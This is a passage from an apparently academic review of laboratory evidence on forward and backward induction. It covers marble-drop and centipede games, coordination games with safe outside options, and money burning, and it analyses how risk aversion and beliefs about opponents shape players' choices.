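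Ghosh and Verbrugge predicted that participants in the new games who aim for their own largest payoff would again take longer to decide in Game 1′ than in Game 3′, but the 2017 paper leaves the analysis of decision times to future research. Later work by the same group has concentrated on simulating players' decision rules in more detail. *An automated method for building cognitive models for turn-based games* (Top, Verbrugge and Ghosh, 2018) automates the conversion of a formal description of a strategy into a simulated player, whose choices and response times researchers can compare with those of real participants.

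### Reasoning about the computer's reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want or intend. A first-order thought concerns someone else's beliefs or wishes, such as "the computer wants the 6". A second-order thought concerns what someone believes about another person's thoughts, such as "the computer thinks I intend to leave it the 6".

Ghosh and colleagues found no explicit reasoning about anyone's thoughts in 16 of the 50 questionnaires, first-order reasoning in 28 and second-order reasoning in 6. P needs a second-order thought to work out by backward induction that the computer will take the 3, because the computer's choice depends on what it expects P to do at the last move. Forward induction in Game 1 takes only a first-order thought about what the computer wants. The computer turned down 4, so it must want more than 4, and only the 6 is left. The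 small number of second-order answers therefore doesn't explain why so few people used forward induction.

The wording of the question may also affect these numbers. After the first experiment, participants described more freely how they thought the computer would move, and Ghosh and Verbrugge found second-order reasoning in 16 of 48 answers. It was about as common among the 17 participants whose play they classified as random (7) as among the 24 steady "expected" players (8). Written explanations are therefore an uncertain guide to how people choose. Participants who gave second-order answers earned an average of only 12 cents more, or three marbles in 48 games, than those who didn't mention the computer's thoughts.

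In 2017 the experimenters tried to encourage such reasoning during play. In certain rounds, they asked half the participants to predict the computer's next move just before the participants made their own first choice. They asked the other half only after the game was over. The timing of the question made no detectable difference to how often participants passed. The Bayes factor was 0.056, so the data were about 18 times more likely if the two groups passed equally often than if they did not.

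A larger study of prompting had a similar result. Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018), in *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games*, gave 93 psychology students three-move games against a rational computer. Asking them to predict its next move didn't improve their choices, and neither did showing the game as a marble drop instead of a table. Training that worked up from one-move to three-move games did help. Verbrugge and colleagues also note that people sometimes make choices that don't fit their own predictions, as B0 did.

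### Was the computer cooperating?

Participants may also have taken b as an invitation to cooperate and aim for the largest joint total. Based on their answers, Ghosh and colleagues classified 20 participants as cooperative, including 15 of the 19 in the class that usually passed and then left the 6 marbles to the computer. One of them, A7, wrote that taking the computer's marbles "felt wrong" even though it was only a computer.

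Participants almost never showed this generosity when it reduced their own payoff. In Games 3 and 4, where P got 4 marbles either way, participants who reached the last move chose the outcome that gave the computer 6 about 40% of the time. In Game 1, where this choice left P with one marble fewer, they made it only 2 times out of 181.

A participant could still have passed in Game 1 because the computer seemed cooperative, while intending to take the 4. But if C gave up the 4 in the hope that P would cooperate, C was badly mistaken, and forward induction attributes this kind of mistake to C. In Game 1, C got the 6 in 2 of the 300 cases in which it played on, or less than 1%, while even a risk-neutral C would have needed a 60% chance to justify giving up the 4.

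C's options were more evenly balanced in Games 3 and 4, where, once P had passed, a 40% chance of the 6 made the gamble worth 3 marbles on average, the same as the sure amount. A risk-neutral C who knew how these participants behaved would have been indifferent, and even a slightly risk-averse one would have taken the 3.

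## The centipede game

In the marble-drop experiments, participants knew that a program had made the surprising move. In the centipede game, both players are people, and each may surprise the other several times. They take turns, and on each turn a player can either end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pile of money or pass. A player who passes gets less than they would have by taking if the opponent takes at the next turn, but more if the opponent passes too.

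The last player does better by taking than by passing, so under backward induction every player takes at the first chance, and any pass is an off-path move. Ghosh and colleagues note that Game 2 of the first marble-drop experiment has the same form. In the centipede game too, then, a player who passes may still intend to take at the next turn.

### The opponent as a lottery

Rosenthal (1981) introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* to argue for a different way of playing such games. He proposed that a player assign a subjective probability to every later move, treat the opponent's future play like a lottery, and work backwards as in any one-person decision.

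Rosenthal starts with a simpler case. You can take x dollars for certain or let a stranger decide what you both get. The stranger can choose nothing for either of you, or $1 million for you and $1 for themselves. Rosenthal asked people what x would make them indifferent between the two options. Even when he told them that the stranger was very sensible, they named a figure below $1 million. Such answers reflect both doubt about the stranger and aversion to risk.

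The payoffs in Rosenthal's centipede are utilities. For illustration, he supposes that a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, capped at 1, where D is the difference in utility. The last player gets 11 by taking and 10 by passing, and so passes 10% of the time. The player before gets 8 by taking and expects 7.3 from passing, and so passes 22% of the time. One turn earlier, taking gives 9 and passing an expected 8.66, so the chance of a pass is 36%. Small doubts about the end of the game accumulate as the calculation moves backward, and passing becomes certain some turns before it reaches the start.

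This rule uses only the payoffs ahead, so a pass that has already happened doesn't change the forecast. Rosenthal raised this difficulty with another example, in which a player has to move after the opponent has done something that no equilibrium allows. He asked whether the player should ignore that evidence, and he thought it hopeless to say anything sensible about the choice without information that isn't in the game tree.

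### What people did at Caltech

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports the first laboratory test of the game. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Westveld and Hoff, 2010) describes the four-move version, which 58 students from Caltech and Pasadena Community College played 281 times. Each student kept the same role for nine or ten games and never met the same opponent twice. The experimenters explained the rules aloud, quizzed the students on them, and paid winnings in cash.

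| Turn | Who moves | Mover gets by taking | Other player gets | Movers who took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| 2 | P | $0.80 | $0.20 | 38% |
| 3 | C | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% |
| 4 | P | $3.20 | $0.80 | 75% |

If P passed at the last turn, P got $1.60 and C got $6.40.

We can apply Rosenthal's method to these amounts. Suppose the opponent's taking at the next turn would leave the mover with x. At each of the first three turns, the mover can take 2x now, and will be able to get 8x if the opponent passes. Under power utility, passing is worthwhile when the chance of the opponent's passing is at least

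$$p^* = \frac{u(2x)-u(x)}{u(8x)-u(x)} = \frac{1}{1+k+k^2}, \qquad k = 2^{1-r}$$

This is 14% (1/7) at r = 0, 23% at r = 0.5 and 33% at r = 1. The figures are the same at all three turns because the amounts double each time. At the first two turns they are upper limits, since a player who reaches another turn may do better by passing again.

P passed 62% of the time at the second turn, far more often than even a cautious C needed to justify passing at the first. At the second turn, P faced a 35% chance that C would pass at the third, which was enough to justify passing at r = 0 and barely enough at r = 1. P passed 25% of the time at the last turn, so passing at the third was worth $2.20 to C on average, against $1.60 for taking. A C who knew this should have passed if C's r was below about 0.6 and taken otherwise. Most took, either because they were cautious or because they expected P to pass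 less often than P did.

When McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied the payoffs by four, the share of first movers who took at once rose from 7% to 15%. Power utility predicts no change. Holt and Laury's finding that people become more cautious at higher stakes would explain the rise, but so would a reluctance to be generous when generosity costs more. In a six-move version, however, only 1% took at the first turn.

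*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that across all versions, one of 138 participants took at every opportunity and nine always passed. Experience made people take sooner. Westveld and Hoff estimate that the four-move games ended about 0.07 turns earlier with each game played, or roughly two-thirds of a turn over a session. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study and found that participants moved somewhat faster towards taking immediately.

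### Altruists and imitators

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by uncertainty about the opponent's motives. In their model, a few players are altruists who always pass. A selfish player may pass early to look like an altruist, so the opponent has to judge whether a pass comes from an altruist or an imitator. The model fits the data best when about 5% of players are altruists and players sometimes make random errors.

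Without the errors, and with r = 0 for everyone, a selfish C passes at the third turn only if P is at least 1/7 likely to be an altruist, because a selfish P will take at the end. If every selfish P passed at the second turn, C would learn nothing from a pass, would still put the chance of an altruist at 5%, and would take. If no selfish P passed, a pass would prove that P was an altruist. In equilibrium, selfish Ps pass just often enough to leave C indifferent between taking and passing. That happens when 35% of all Ps pass, because the altruists, who are 5% of all Ps, are then 1/7 of those who pass. A 35% chance of a pass is more than C needs at the first turn, so every C passes there.

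If everyone has r = 1 and everyone knows it, a selfish C will pass at the third turn only if there is at least a 1/3 chance that P is an altruist. For a third of the Ps who pass at the second turn to be altruists, at most 15% of all Ps can pass there, which is too few to make passing at the first turn worthwhile for a selfish C. The equilibrium therefore changes. P will pass only if a third of the Cs who passed at the first turn are altruists, so only 15% of first movers pass, instead of all of them. This change occurs at an r just below 0.5.

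This calculation uses the payoffs and the simplified model, not McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates. In it, presumed risk aversion has a large effect on C's first move, because that move depends on how much evidence of altruism the players would require later, and cautious players require more. If altruists are that rare, r = 1 is hard to reconcile with the 93% of first movers who passed.

A second experiment, which Mark Fey ran with McKelvey and Palfrey, gave evidence against the altruist explanation. According to the Caltech article, the two shares began equal, and each pass moved money from the smaller share to the larger without changing the total. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game. Over half the games still went beyond the first move, but they ended soon afterwards.

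The researchers turned to quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make errors, but less often when an error would reduce their payoff more, and know that others err too. In the model's simplest form, everyone is equally prone to error, so a pass gives no information about the player who made it. But Westveld and Hoff found that games with a player in common tended to have similar outcomes. People differ in lasting ways, so a pass should give some information about the player who made it.

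### A pass as evidence of thought

If some players are altruists, someone who has passed is more likely to pass again. But a pass can also be a sign that the player is less likely to pass later. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) presents a model, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players think everyone else is level 0, level-2 players think everyone else is level 0 or 1, and so on. Each player knows the relative numbers of players at the levels below their own, and revises their estimate of the opponent's level after every move.

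In the four-move game, a level-2 C may think P is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1. A level-0 P passes half the time at every turn. A level-1 P expects C to play randomly, so this P always passes at the second turn, hoping to collect the $3.20, and always takes at the fourth. Before play begins, C therefore puts the chance that P would pass at the fourth turn at 25%, because only a level-0 P ever passes there, and does so half the time.

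Then P passes at the second turn. Level-1 players do this twice as often as level-0 players, so the chance that P is level 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance that P will pass at the end falls from 25% to 17%. A risk-neutral C needs only 14%, so still passes at the third turn. A C with r = 0.5 needs 23%, so would have passed at the original 25% but takes at 17%. This C's decision to take depends on both risk aversion and the inference from P's pass.

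*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an unusual prediction of the theory, that the way players enter their choices affects when they take. Participants played six centipede games in three ways: turn by turn, by specifying a choice for every turn in advance, and by naming only the turn at which they would first take. The last method gives players fewer options. In a four-move game, a first mover who picks at random takes on the first turn half the time when choosing turn by turn, but only a third of the time when choosing among "take at turn 1", "take at turn 3" and "never take". The theory predicts that more sophisticated players expect this and wait longer under the last method.

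As predicted, all six games ended later under the third method. Turn-by-turn play and complete advance plans, which the theory treats as equivalent, differed detectably in only one game. The theory fitted best when Hu and colleagues added quantal errors. These results support the idea that people allow for opponents who choose at random. They are weaker evidence that people revise their beliefs after a pass, because Hu and colleagues inferred those beliefs from choices.

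### Asking players what they want and believe

In Healy's *Epistemic Experiments* (2024), students at Ohio State University played a six-move centipede game four times against different opponents. In the last two games, they also stated how they valued each outcome and how likely they thought the opponent was to take at each remaining turn. They had a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

Healy measured how much a participant valued an outcome by finding a gamble between a very good prize and a very bad one that the participant liked exactly as much. The chance of winning the very good prize was the outcome's value. This value reflects both the participant's concern for the opponent's money and their attitude to risk.

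Three groups faced different payoffs. Based on the dollar amounts, the table shows how likely the opponent must be to pass for a selfish first mover to find passing worthwhile at the first turn.

| Version | Take now | Opponent takes next | Opponent passes, then take | Chance needed at r = 0 | At r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to pass | $12 | $11 | $17 | 17% | 20% |
| Costly to pass | $24 | $22 | $25 | 67% | 68% |
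| Winner takes nearly all | $15 | $1 | $19 | 78% | 92% |

In the first two versions, risk aversion hardly matters because the amounts at stake are small compared with what the player gets anyway.

In the final game of the cheap version, nobody took in the first three turns, and play most often reached the last turn before someone took. Healy found that in 44% of the situations he examined, the player to move preferred passing whatever the opponent did next, because they were willing to lose $1 to give the opponent several dollars more. These players passed 90% of the time. Selfish players also passed, and most players without such altruistic preferences correctly thought the opponent was reasonably likely to pass.

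The share of altruists fell to about 9% in the other two versions. More than two-thirds of the costly games ended within two turns. When the winner got nearly everything, 68% of first movers ended the game on the first turn, and no game went beyond the third. This is close to what backward induction predicts.

A pass therefore calls for different readings in different versions. Healy checked whether each pass was the best choice given the player's own stated values and beliefs, looking one round ahead. In the cheap version, 211 of 244 passes were, compared with 23 of 54 in the costly version and 8 of 36 in the winner-take-all version. An opponent who assumed that a pass had a sensible reason would usually have been right in the cheap version but wrong in the winner-take-all version. Healy suspects that a few careless participants made many of the unexplained passes.

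Healy could barely test whether people who saw a surprising pass stopped believing that the opponent was rational. In the cheap version, no one was surprised, because no one was confident both that the opponent was rational and that the opponent would take. In the winner-take-all version, few people passed, and Healy could record the second mover's new beliefs only if the second mover also passed, which left ten cases. The handful who had been confident on both points became more convinced of the opponent's rationality. But the sample excludes second movers who took the money, whether because they decided the opponent was a fool or because they decided the opponent was sensible.

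Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, avoided this gap by asking every second mover who saw a pass. In a three-turn game, C could take 20, leaving P with 10. If C passed, P could take 40, leaving C with 10. If P also passed, C chose between 40 for C with 30 for P, and 25 for C with 45 for P. A risk-neutral P should pass only if C is at least 67% likely to choose the split that gives P 45. For a P with r = 1, the threshold is 71%. In a second version, the two players' payoffs always totalled 50, and Wang kept the risk-neutral thresholds the same.

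Wang had 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh play 15 rounds, half of them in each version. Second movers first stated, in percentages, how likely they thought each combination of C's plan and forecast was, and did so again if C passed. Under forward induction, a pass means that C expects P to pass and plans to take the 40. Very few second movers became certain of this in either version, and fewer did when the total was constant (p = 0.09). Before the pass, however, more second movers in the constant-total game had been certain that C would reason well and take at once, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.14).

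So the second movers who had the most confidence in C seem to have lost it most readily. This fits the mistake reading better than the search for a rational plan, at least where a pass can't increase the total. But the test was strict, because it counted a second mover who gave the forward-induction explanation 95% the same as one who gave it 0%. Wang's payment rule also assumed risk neutrality. A risk-averse person who is 95% sure does better under that rule by reporting a less extreme belief, so risk aversion may have made beliefs look less certain than they were. And because second movers had chosen their moves in advance, Wang couldn't observe whether their new beliefs would have changed those moves.

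### Measured attitudes to risk

Healy also gave participants 16 choices between gambles, some based on Holt and Laury's menu, to estimate their attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities. These choices could show whether less risk-averse participants passed more often. But Healy's analysis of the centipede games explains passing by participants' stated values and beliefs, and Healy doesn't report whether risk aversion predicted it.

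The closest available answer comes from the trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to return. Sending resembles passing because it pays only if the other player is generous. *Is it All Connected?*, which measured many kinds of economic behaviour in the same people, found that behaviour in the trust game was unrelated to attitudes to risk or uncertainty. If the same is true of passing, a second mover is probably wrong to treat a pass as a sign of willingness to take risks. However, the result may not carry over to the centipede game, which has more turns and different payoffs.

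Evidence from higher stakes doesn't settle the question either. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2026) studies over 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants take turns spinning a wheel, and the highest total that doesn't exceed a dollar wins a place in the final. Their departures from backward induction fit a model of error and limited foresight, in which many contestants try only to beat the next person. Apart from small bonuses, a contestant either wins or loses, so anyone who maximises expected utility should pick the option with the higher chance of winning, whatever their r. The show is good evidence that people fail to look ahead when a lot is at stake, but attitudes to risk can have little effect on their choices.

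### Choices that would separate the explanations

An early pass fits at least four kinds of player: one who is generous, one who has made an error, one who expects the opponent to be generous, and one who is willing to take the risk. Of these, only the first two fit a pass on the last turn, because no one moves afterwards and the player can't gain by passing. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, a P who passed on the last turn gave up $1.60 for certain and added $5.60 to C's winnings.

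To tell generosity from error, an experimenter can keep the cost of that last pass the same but remove the opponent's gain. Generous players should then stop passing, while careless players should pass about as often as before.

To separate a player's optimism about the opponent from their tolerance for risk, an experimenter must control the odds. Suppose a machine replaces the opponent and passes with an announced probability of 20%, while the four-move payoffs stay the same. A player with r below about 0.36 should then pass, and a more risk-averse player should take, regardless of how kind they think people are. The table shows what each type of player would do if the other motives were absent.

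| Reason for the early pass | Last turn | Last turn, opponent gains nothing | Machine that passes 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Passes | Takes | Depends on r |
| Error | Sometimes passes | Sometimes passes | Sometimes passes |
| Expects generosity | Takes | Takes | Depends on r |
| Tolerance of risk | Takes | Takes | Passes |

*Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which pairs played one block of games with a fixed limit of ten turns and another in which the computer could end the game early. The chance of this rose steadily, reaching certainty by the tenth turn. The second block adds a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's character, but it also gives the opponent a reason to take sooner. A player who takes earlier may therefore be reacting to the computer or to the opponent. Playing against a machine with fixed, announced odds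 would remove that ambiguity.

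## Coordination games with a safe outside option

A pass in the centipede game can have many motives, and one pass often follows another. Economists have more often tested forward induction in a shorter game that allows only one surprising move. C can take a safe payment, which ends the game, or decline it. If C declines, both players choose at the same time.

The second stage is usually a battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. Each picks X or Y, and the payoffs are in points:

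| | P picks X | P picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| C picks X | C gets 600, P gets 200 | both get 0 |
| C picks Y | both get 0 | C gets 200, P gets 600 |

If both players expect X, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true of Y. Backward induction starts by solving this last stage, but the stage has more than one solution. If the players would settle on Y, C should take any safe payment above 200. If they would settle on X, C should decline any payment below 600.

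### What C reveals by declining

Suppose the safe payment is 300. If C declines it and then picks Y, C gets at most 200, so C would not sensibly plan to do both. If C declines, P should therefore expect C to pick X and should pick X too, since P then gets 200 rather than nothing. C can foresee this, so C declines and gets 600. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) reports that Elon Kohlberg used a game of this kind in 1981 when he first proposed forward induction.

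Each step compares sure amounts, so nobody's attitude to risk affects the solution. In Reny's game, forward induction changed P's reply but not the ending. Here it also changes the ending, because it selects one of the two solutions of the last stage. Battigalli's proof that forward and backward induction lead to the same ending doesn't cover this game, since P has to choose without seeing whether C has picked X or Y.

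Treating C's move as a slip also has a different effect here than in Reny's game, where a C who slipped would go on to take the 3. In the battle of the sexes, X and Y are both sensible choices after a slip, so P can only rely on what people usually do when there is no safe payment.

### How confident C has to be

If C isn't certain that P will pick X, declining the 300 is a gamble on 600 or nothing. With power utility and r below 1, the chance of X that makes the gamble worthwhile is

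$$p^* = \frac{u(300)}{u(600)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1-r}$$

This is 50% at r = 0 and 71% at r = 0.5. A C who thinks P is 60% likely to pick X should decline if risk-neutral and take the 300 if r is 0.5. (The formula can't be used at r = 1 or more here, because C might get nothing.)

Risk aversion therefore affects whether C declines the 300, but not what C does next. As in Reny's Game 1, this is because a C who prefers the gamble on X to 300 also prefers it to 200, the most Y could bring. Once C has declined, X is better than Y if P is at least 25% likely to pick X at r = 0, or 37% at r = 0.5, and C needed far more confidence than that to decline. P makes no move in between, so C has seen nothing that could change its belief about P.

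P's own risk aversion matters if P isn't sure that C declined deliberately. At r = 0, P should pick X if C is at least 75% likely to pick X, but at r = 0.5 this threshold falls to 63%, because a risk-averse P values 600 at less than three times as much as 200. Risk aversion therefore makes P more willing to pick X, so a C who presumes that P is risk-averse has more reason to decline the 300. In Reny's game, by contrast, risk aversion made P less willing to pass.

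These percentages apply when points are money. If each point instead raises the chance of winning one fixed prize by the same amount, an expected-utility maximiser acts as if r were 0, whatever their attitude to monetary risk.

### Payments that should carry no message

If the safe payment falls to 100, C might decline it in the hope of getting either 600 or 200, so P can't tell which C is after. A risk-neutral C (r = 0) should decline whatever C expects P to do, because picking X is worth at least 150 if P is at least 25% likely to pick X, and picking Y is worth more than 150 otherwise. P therefore learns nothing from seeing a risk-neutral C decline.

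Taking the 100 becomes defensible when r exceeds about 0.40. At r = 0.5, C should take it if C thinks the chance that P will pick X is between 29% and 41%. If C declines, P can rule out beliefs in that range but still doesn't know whether C will pick X or Y. Forward induction therefore predicts that a payment of 300 will lead the players to X and that a payment of 100 will not.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, carried out the best-known test. They compared the plain battle of the sexes with versions in which one player could take a certain payoff instead. The comparisons bear on forward induction in different ways:

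| Version | Forward induction predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No safe payment | Nothing | Basis for comparison |
| C can take more than 200 | C declines, both pick X | The option changed play, but support for forward induction was limited |
| C can take less than 200 | Nothing | X still stood out as the choice to make |
| No payment, C chooses first but P doesn't see the choice | Nothing | The order of moves still helped players coordinate |

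The result for the low payment is the hardest for forward induction to explain. Shahriar (2011), in *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point*, points out that the option favoured C's preferred outcome even when it paid C less than either X or Y would. Cooper and colleagues explain this by a focal point, an outcome that players choose because something makes it stand out. Only C receives an offer, which may be enough to make C's favourite the obvious choice. Knowing that C chooses first can have the same effect, even though P doesn't see the choice and the game is logically equivalent to one with simultaneous moves.

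In the earlier experiments, P got less when C took the safe payment than when both picked X, so P may also have wanted to reward C for playing on. Shahriar ran a version that removed this motive. The option still made C's favourite outcome focal, and the effect was stronger than in the earlier experiments.

To measure what forward induction adds, we should therefore compare the high payment with the low one, not with the plain game, and look at P's choices separately from C's. When the safe payment is 300, cautious or doubtful Cs take it and leave. The Cs who remain will pick X more often than Cs in the plain game, even if no P draws any conclusion from C's decision to decline the payment. P could not leave, so a change in P's choices is better evidence that someone has made the inference.

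Blume and colleagues report that players in a 1994 study by Cooper and co-authors benefited from having an outside option but often took it when they should have declined it by forward induction. This is weak evidence against forward induction, because a C who fully understands the argument but thinks P is only 60% likely to follow it should take 300 at r = 0.5.

### Avoiding losses

Cachon and Camerer (1996) offered another explanation in *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*. In their games, a group can settle on several outcomes, and everyone agrees which is best. Each player chooses an effort level and wants to be close to the group's median choice. Groups usually began with outcomes that paid everyone less than the best one would have.

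Cachon and Camerer then charged a fee to play. Suppose, for illustration, that low effort by everyone pays each player 100, high effort by everyone pays 200, and the fee is 150. If players can refuse to pay, anyone who pays must be hoping for the 200, since 100 would mean a loss of 50. This inference is forward induction, and coordination did improve when the fee was optional.

But coordination also improved when the fee was compulsory. A player who has to pay reveals nothing by paying, so forward induction can't explain the improvement. Cachon and Camerer proposed a principle they called loss avoidance: players avoid strategies that are certain to lose money, and expect others to do the same. Loss avoidance wasn't always enough. When the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's payoff, an optional fee moved groups to better outcomes but a compulsory one didn't, so forward induction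 seems to have contributed something in this harder game.

The same distinction applies to earlier evidence. Blume and colleagues cite experiments in which John Van Huyck and co-authors auctioned the right to play a similar game and found support for forward induction. Paying a high price shows some confidence, but it also makes low payoffs feel like losses, and the auction alone can't separate these two effects.

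In the battle of the sexes, a C who has declined 300 may think of 200 as a loss of 100. If P expects C to avoid that loss, P expects X, just as under forward induction. But a C who has declined the low payment of 100 comes out ahead with either 200 or 600, so loss avoidance gives P no reason to expect X. A focal point remains the better explanation in that case.

Thinking in terms of losses could also change how much risk C will accept. *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer 1997) describes an experiment in which people received $10 and then chose between losing $5 for certain and an even chance of losing $10 or nothing. Others received nothing in advance and chose between gaining $5 for certain and an even chance of gaining $10 or nothing. The final amounts were the same, but the first group gambled more often. In Reny's Game 1, a confused C who has given up 4 might likewise see the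 sure 3 as a loss of 1, and so be more willing to gamble than a measurement of r based on gains would suggest.

Curello and colleagues proved in 2025 that access to an outside option always makes a person's choices less risk-averse if the person can still use the option after learning the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply here, because C can't go back to a payment already declined.

### When the players already have a fair solution

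*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reports sessions held in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, in which forward induction failed badly. In the second stage, two players, C and P, could agree on an equal split of 6 points each or an unequal split of 9 for C and 3 for P. If they chose differently, both got nothing. In about half the rounds, chosen at random, C could first take a safe 7, which gave P 4. The 154 students played 50 rounds with changing partners.

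The equal split is a natural solution when there is no safe payment, and pairs reached it 86% of the time. If C expects the same split after declining the safe payment, C should take the 7, since the equal split pays C only 6. Forward induction leads to the opposite advice. A C who declines 7 can't be aiming for 6, so P should expect C to choose the unequal split, and P should accept the 3.

C took the 7 in 88% of the rounds that offered it. Fewer than 2% of these rounds ended in the 9 and 3 that forward induction predicts. In the roughly 225 cases where C declined, the players chose as follows:

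| | Without the safe payment | After C declined 7 |
|---|---|---|
| C chose the unequal split | 11% | 57% |
| P chose the unequal split | 4% | 18% |
| The two choices didn't match | 14% | 49% |

The rise from 11% to 57% happened because Cs who were content with an equal split took the 7 and dropped out. Counting all rounds with a safe payment, C declined it and then chose the unequal split only 7% of the time, which is less than 11%. The option therefore did not make the remaining Cs more ambitious, and the rise is not strong support for forward induction.

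P's choices are more informative. The increase from 4% to 18% suggests that a few people drew the right conclusion from C's move. Balkenborg and Nagel found the increase in 10 of 13 sessions, although it was not statistically significant in the first eight alone.

Giving up 7 for a chance of 9 requires C to be 78% confident of getting the 9 at r = 0 and 88% at r = 0.5. Given P's actual choices, the chance was only 18%, so going for the 9 yielded 1.6 points on average. Accepting the unequal split is better for P only if C is at least 67% likely to choose it at r = 0, or 59% at r = 0.5. C chose it 57% of the time, so a P who knew this would have done better to insist on the equal split at either level of risk aversion.

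Attitudes to risk cannot explain the 43% of Cs who declined 7 and then chose a split that could bring them at most 6, if they cared only about their own points. Balkenborg and Nagel consider the possibility that some preferred 6 each to 7 for themselves and 4 for P. If P thinks such people are common, P can take declining the 7 as a sign of fairness as easily as of ambition, and the forward-induction argument no longer works. In their analysis of players who care about fairness, however, the solution in which fair-minded Cs decline requires four steps of reasoning. They think this is too much for most people, and that a simpler solution in which every C takes the 7 fits the data better.

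A plainer explanation is that C didn't know what P would do. At even odds, going for the 9 is worth 4.5, so C should take the 7. Balkenborg and Nagel grant that this fits their results, but object that it can't explain why forward induction did well elsewhere in a symmetric battle of the sexes. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. In that game, a risk-neutral C is indifferent at even odds between 300 and a chance of 600, so a little optimism is enough to make C decline the 300, whereas the Bonn payoffs required much more.

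Experience did not supply that confidence. In the last five rounds, when players submitted complete plans, Ps were more willing to accept the unequal split in sessions where Cs had tried for it more often earlier (rank correlation 0.63), so they did respond to what they had seen. But even in those sessions, Ps never accepted it often enough to make declining the outside option profitable.

### Burning money and keeping quiet

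C can also send a message by burning some of C's own money before the game. Suppose C can burn 250 points before a battle of the sexes with no safe payment. Burning and then picking Y would leave C with a loss, so if C burns, C must be aiming for the 600, and P should pick X. C can therefore secure 350 by burning. If C doesn't burn, C must expect more than 350, which C can get only if both pick X. So P should pick X in either case, and C gets 600 without burning anything. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel published this argument in 1992.

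Risk aversion can interfere with this argument if C has less to burn. Suppose C can burn 100, which would leave C with 100 after settling on Y. At r = 0, that plan makes no sense, because C can guarantee an average of 150 without burning by picking X at random a quarter of the time. At r = 0.5, the best such guarantee is worth only as much as about 80 points for certain, so burning 100 and picking Y can be sensible if C has no idea what P will do without the burning. P can then no longer infer from the burning that C will pick X, and the argument fails at its first step. As with the safe payment of 100, this change happens at r ≈ 0.40, close to the laboratory average.

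Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested burning money in 2005. According to Blume and colleagues, the results supported Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction when participants saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw a table of complete plans, although the two forms contain the same strategies and payoffs. Participants seem to need to see an action, or a missed chance to act, before they ask what it means. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt had reported a similar limit in 1995, finding that forward induction predicted well only in simple games where it amounts to ruling out a dominated strategy.

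Blume and colleagues let both players pay to send a message before a stag hunt, a game in which a safe action pays 800 and a risky one pays 1,000 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral player (r = 0) needs to be 80% sure that the other will choose the risky action before choosing it too, and a player with r = 0.5 needs to be 89% sure. Without messages, players usually end up choosing the safe action. When a message cost something, but less than the 200 each player gains if both choose the risky action instead of the safe one, the most common behaviour was to send no message and choose the risky action.

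This happened from the start, so players had not learned it during the experiment. When the message cost more than 200, nobody could gain by sending it, and play returned to the safe action. The presence of a message button alone therefore doesn't explain the result, whereas in Cooper and colleagues' experiment an option that should have been irrelevant did affect play. The prediction also assumes more of players than the reasoning about C's 300 does. Belief in each other's rationality isn't enough to determine what silence means, so players must first expect a particular equilibrium and then ask who would gain by departing from it.

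Choices alone can't distinguish a player who reasons this way from one who thinks C should get the better deal for having moved first. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, therefore asked participants for detailed reports while they played a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many reports showed an excellent grasp of the argument, and these were more closely associated with the choices forward induction predicts than were reports that appealed to a first-mover advantage. Some participants may have worked out the argument only when asked to explain themselves, but at least part of the support for forward induction in these games comes from players who can state the reasoning.

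## Predicting whether another person will play safe

Once C has declined 300 points in the battle of the sexes, P can expect X without knowing how cautious C is. In other games, if C seems confused or gave up too little for the move to reveal a plan, P has to estimate how much risk C will accept. Researchers have tested such estimates in experiments where one person makes a risky choice and another predicts it, with no surprising move to interpret.

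### Estimating how many people choose each lottery

Huck and Weizsäcker (2002), in *Do players correctly estimate what others do?*, asked one group of participants to estimate how often another group had chosen each lottery in a series of pairs. They rewarded accuracy with a bidding procedure and with a quadratic scoring rule, under which the penalty grows with the square of the error.

On average, participants correctly identified the lottery that more people had chosen, but their estimates were too close to 50%. If 80% of the second group had chosen one lottery, for example, the average estimate would be between 50% and 80%.

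As in Wang's centipede experiment, risk aversion may have led participants to report less extreme beliefs than they held. But the bidding procedure gave similar overall results, though less accurate predictions, so the scoring rule can't be the only cause.

A person may be able to identify the more popular lottery without any insight into how cautious other people are. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Risk, complexity, and deviations from expected-value maximization* (Huck and Weizsäcker, 1999), participants on average chose the lottery with the higher expected payoff in every task, and avoided risk only in some. Someone who only compared expected payoffs would have predicted the majority correctly each time. This method predicts that C will gamble, because 3.5 is more than 3, but it does not account for a C whose r is above 0.48.

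### Do other people seem bolder?

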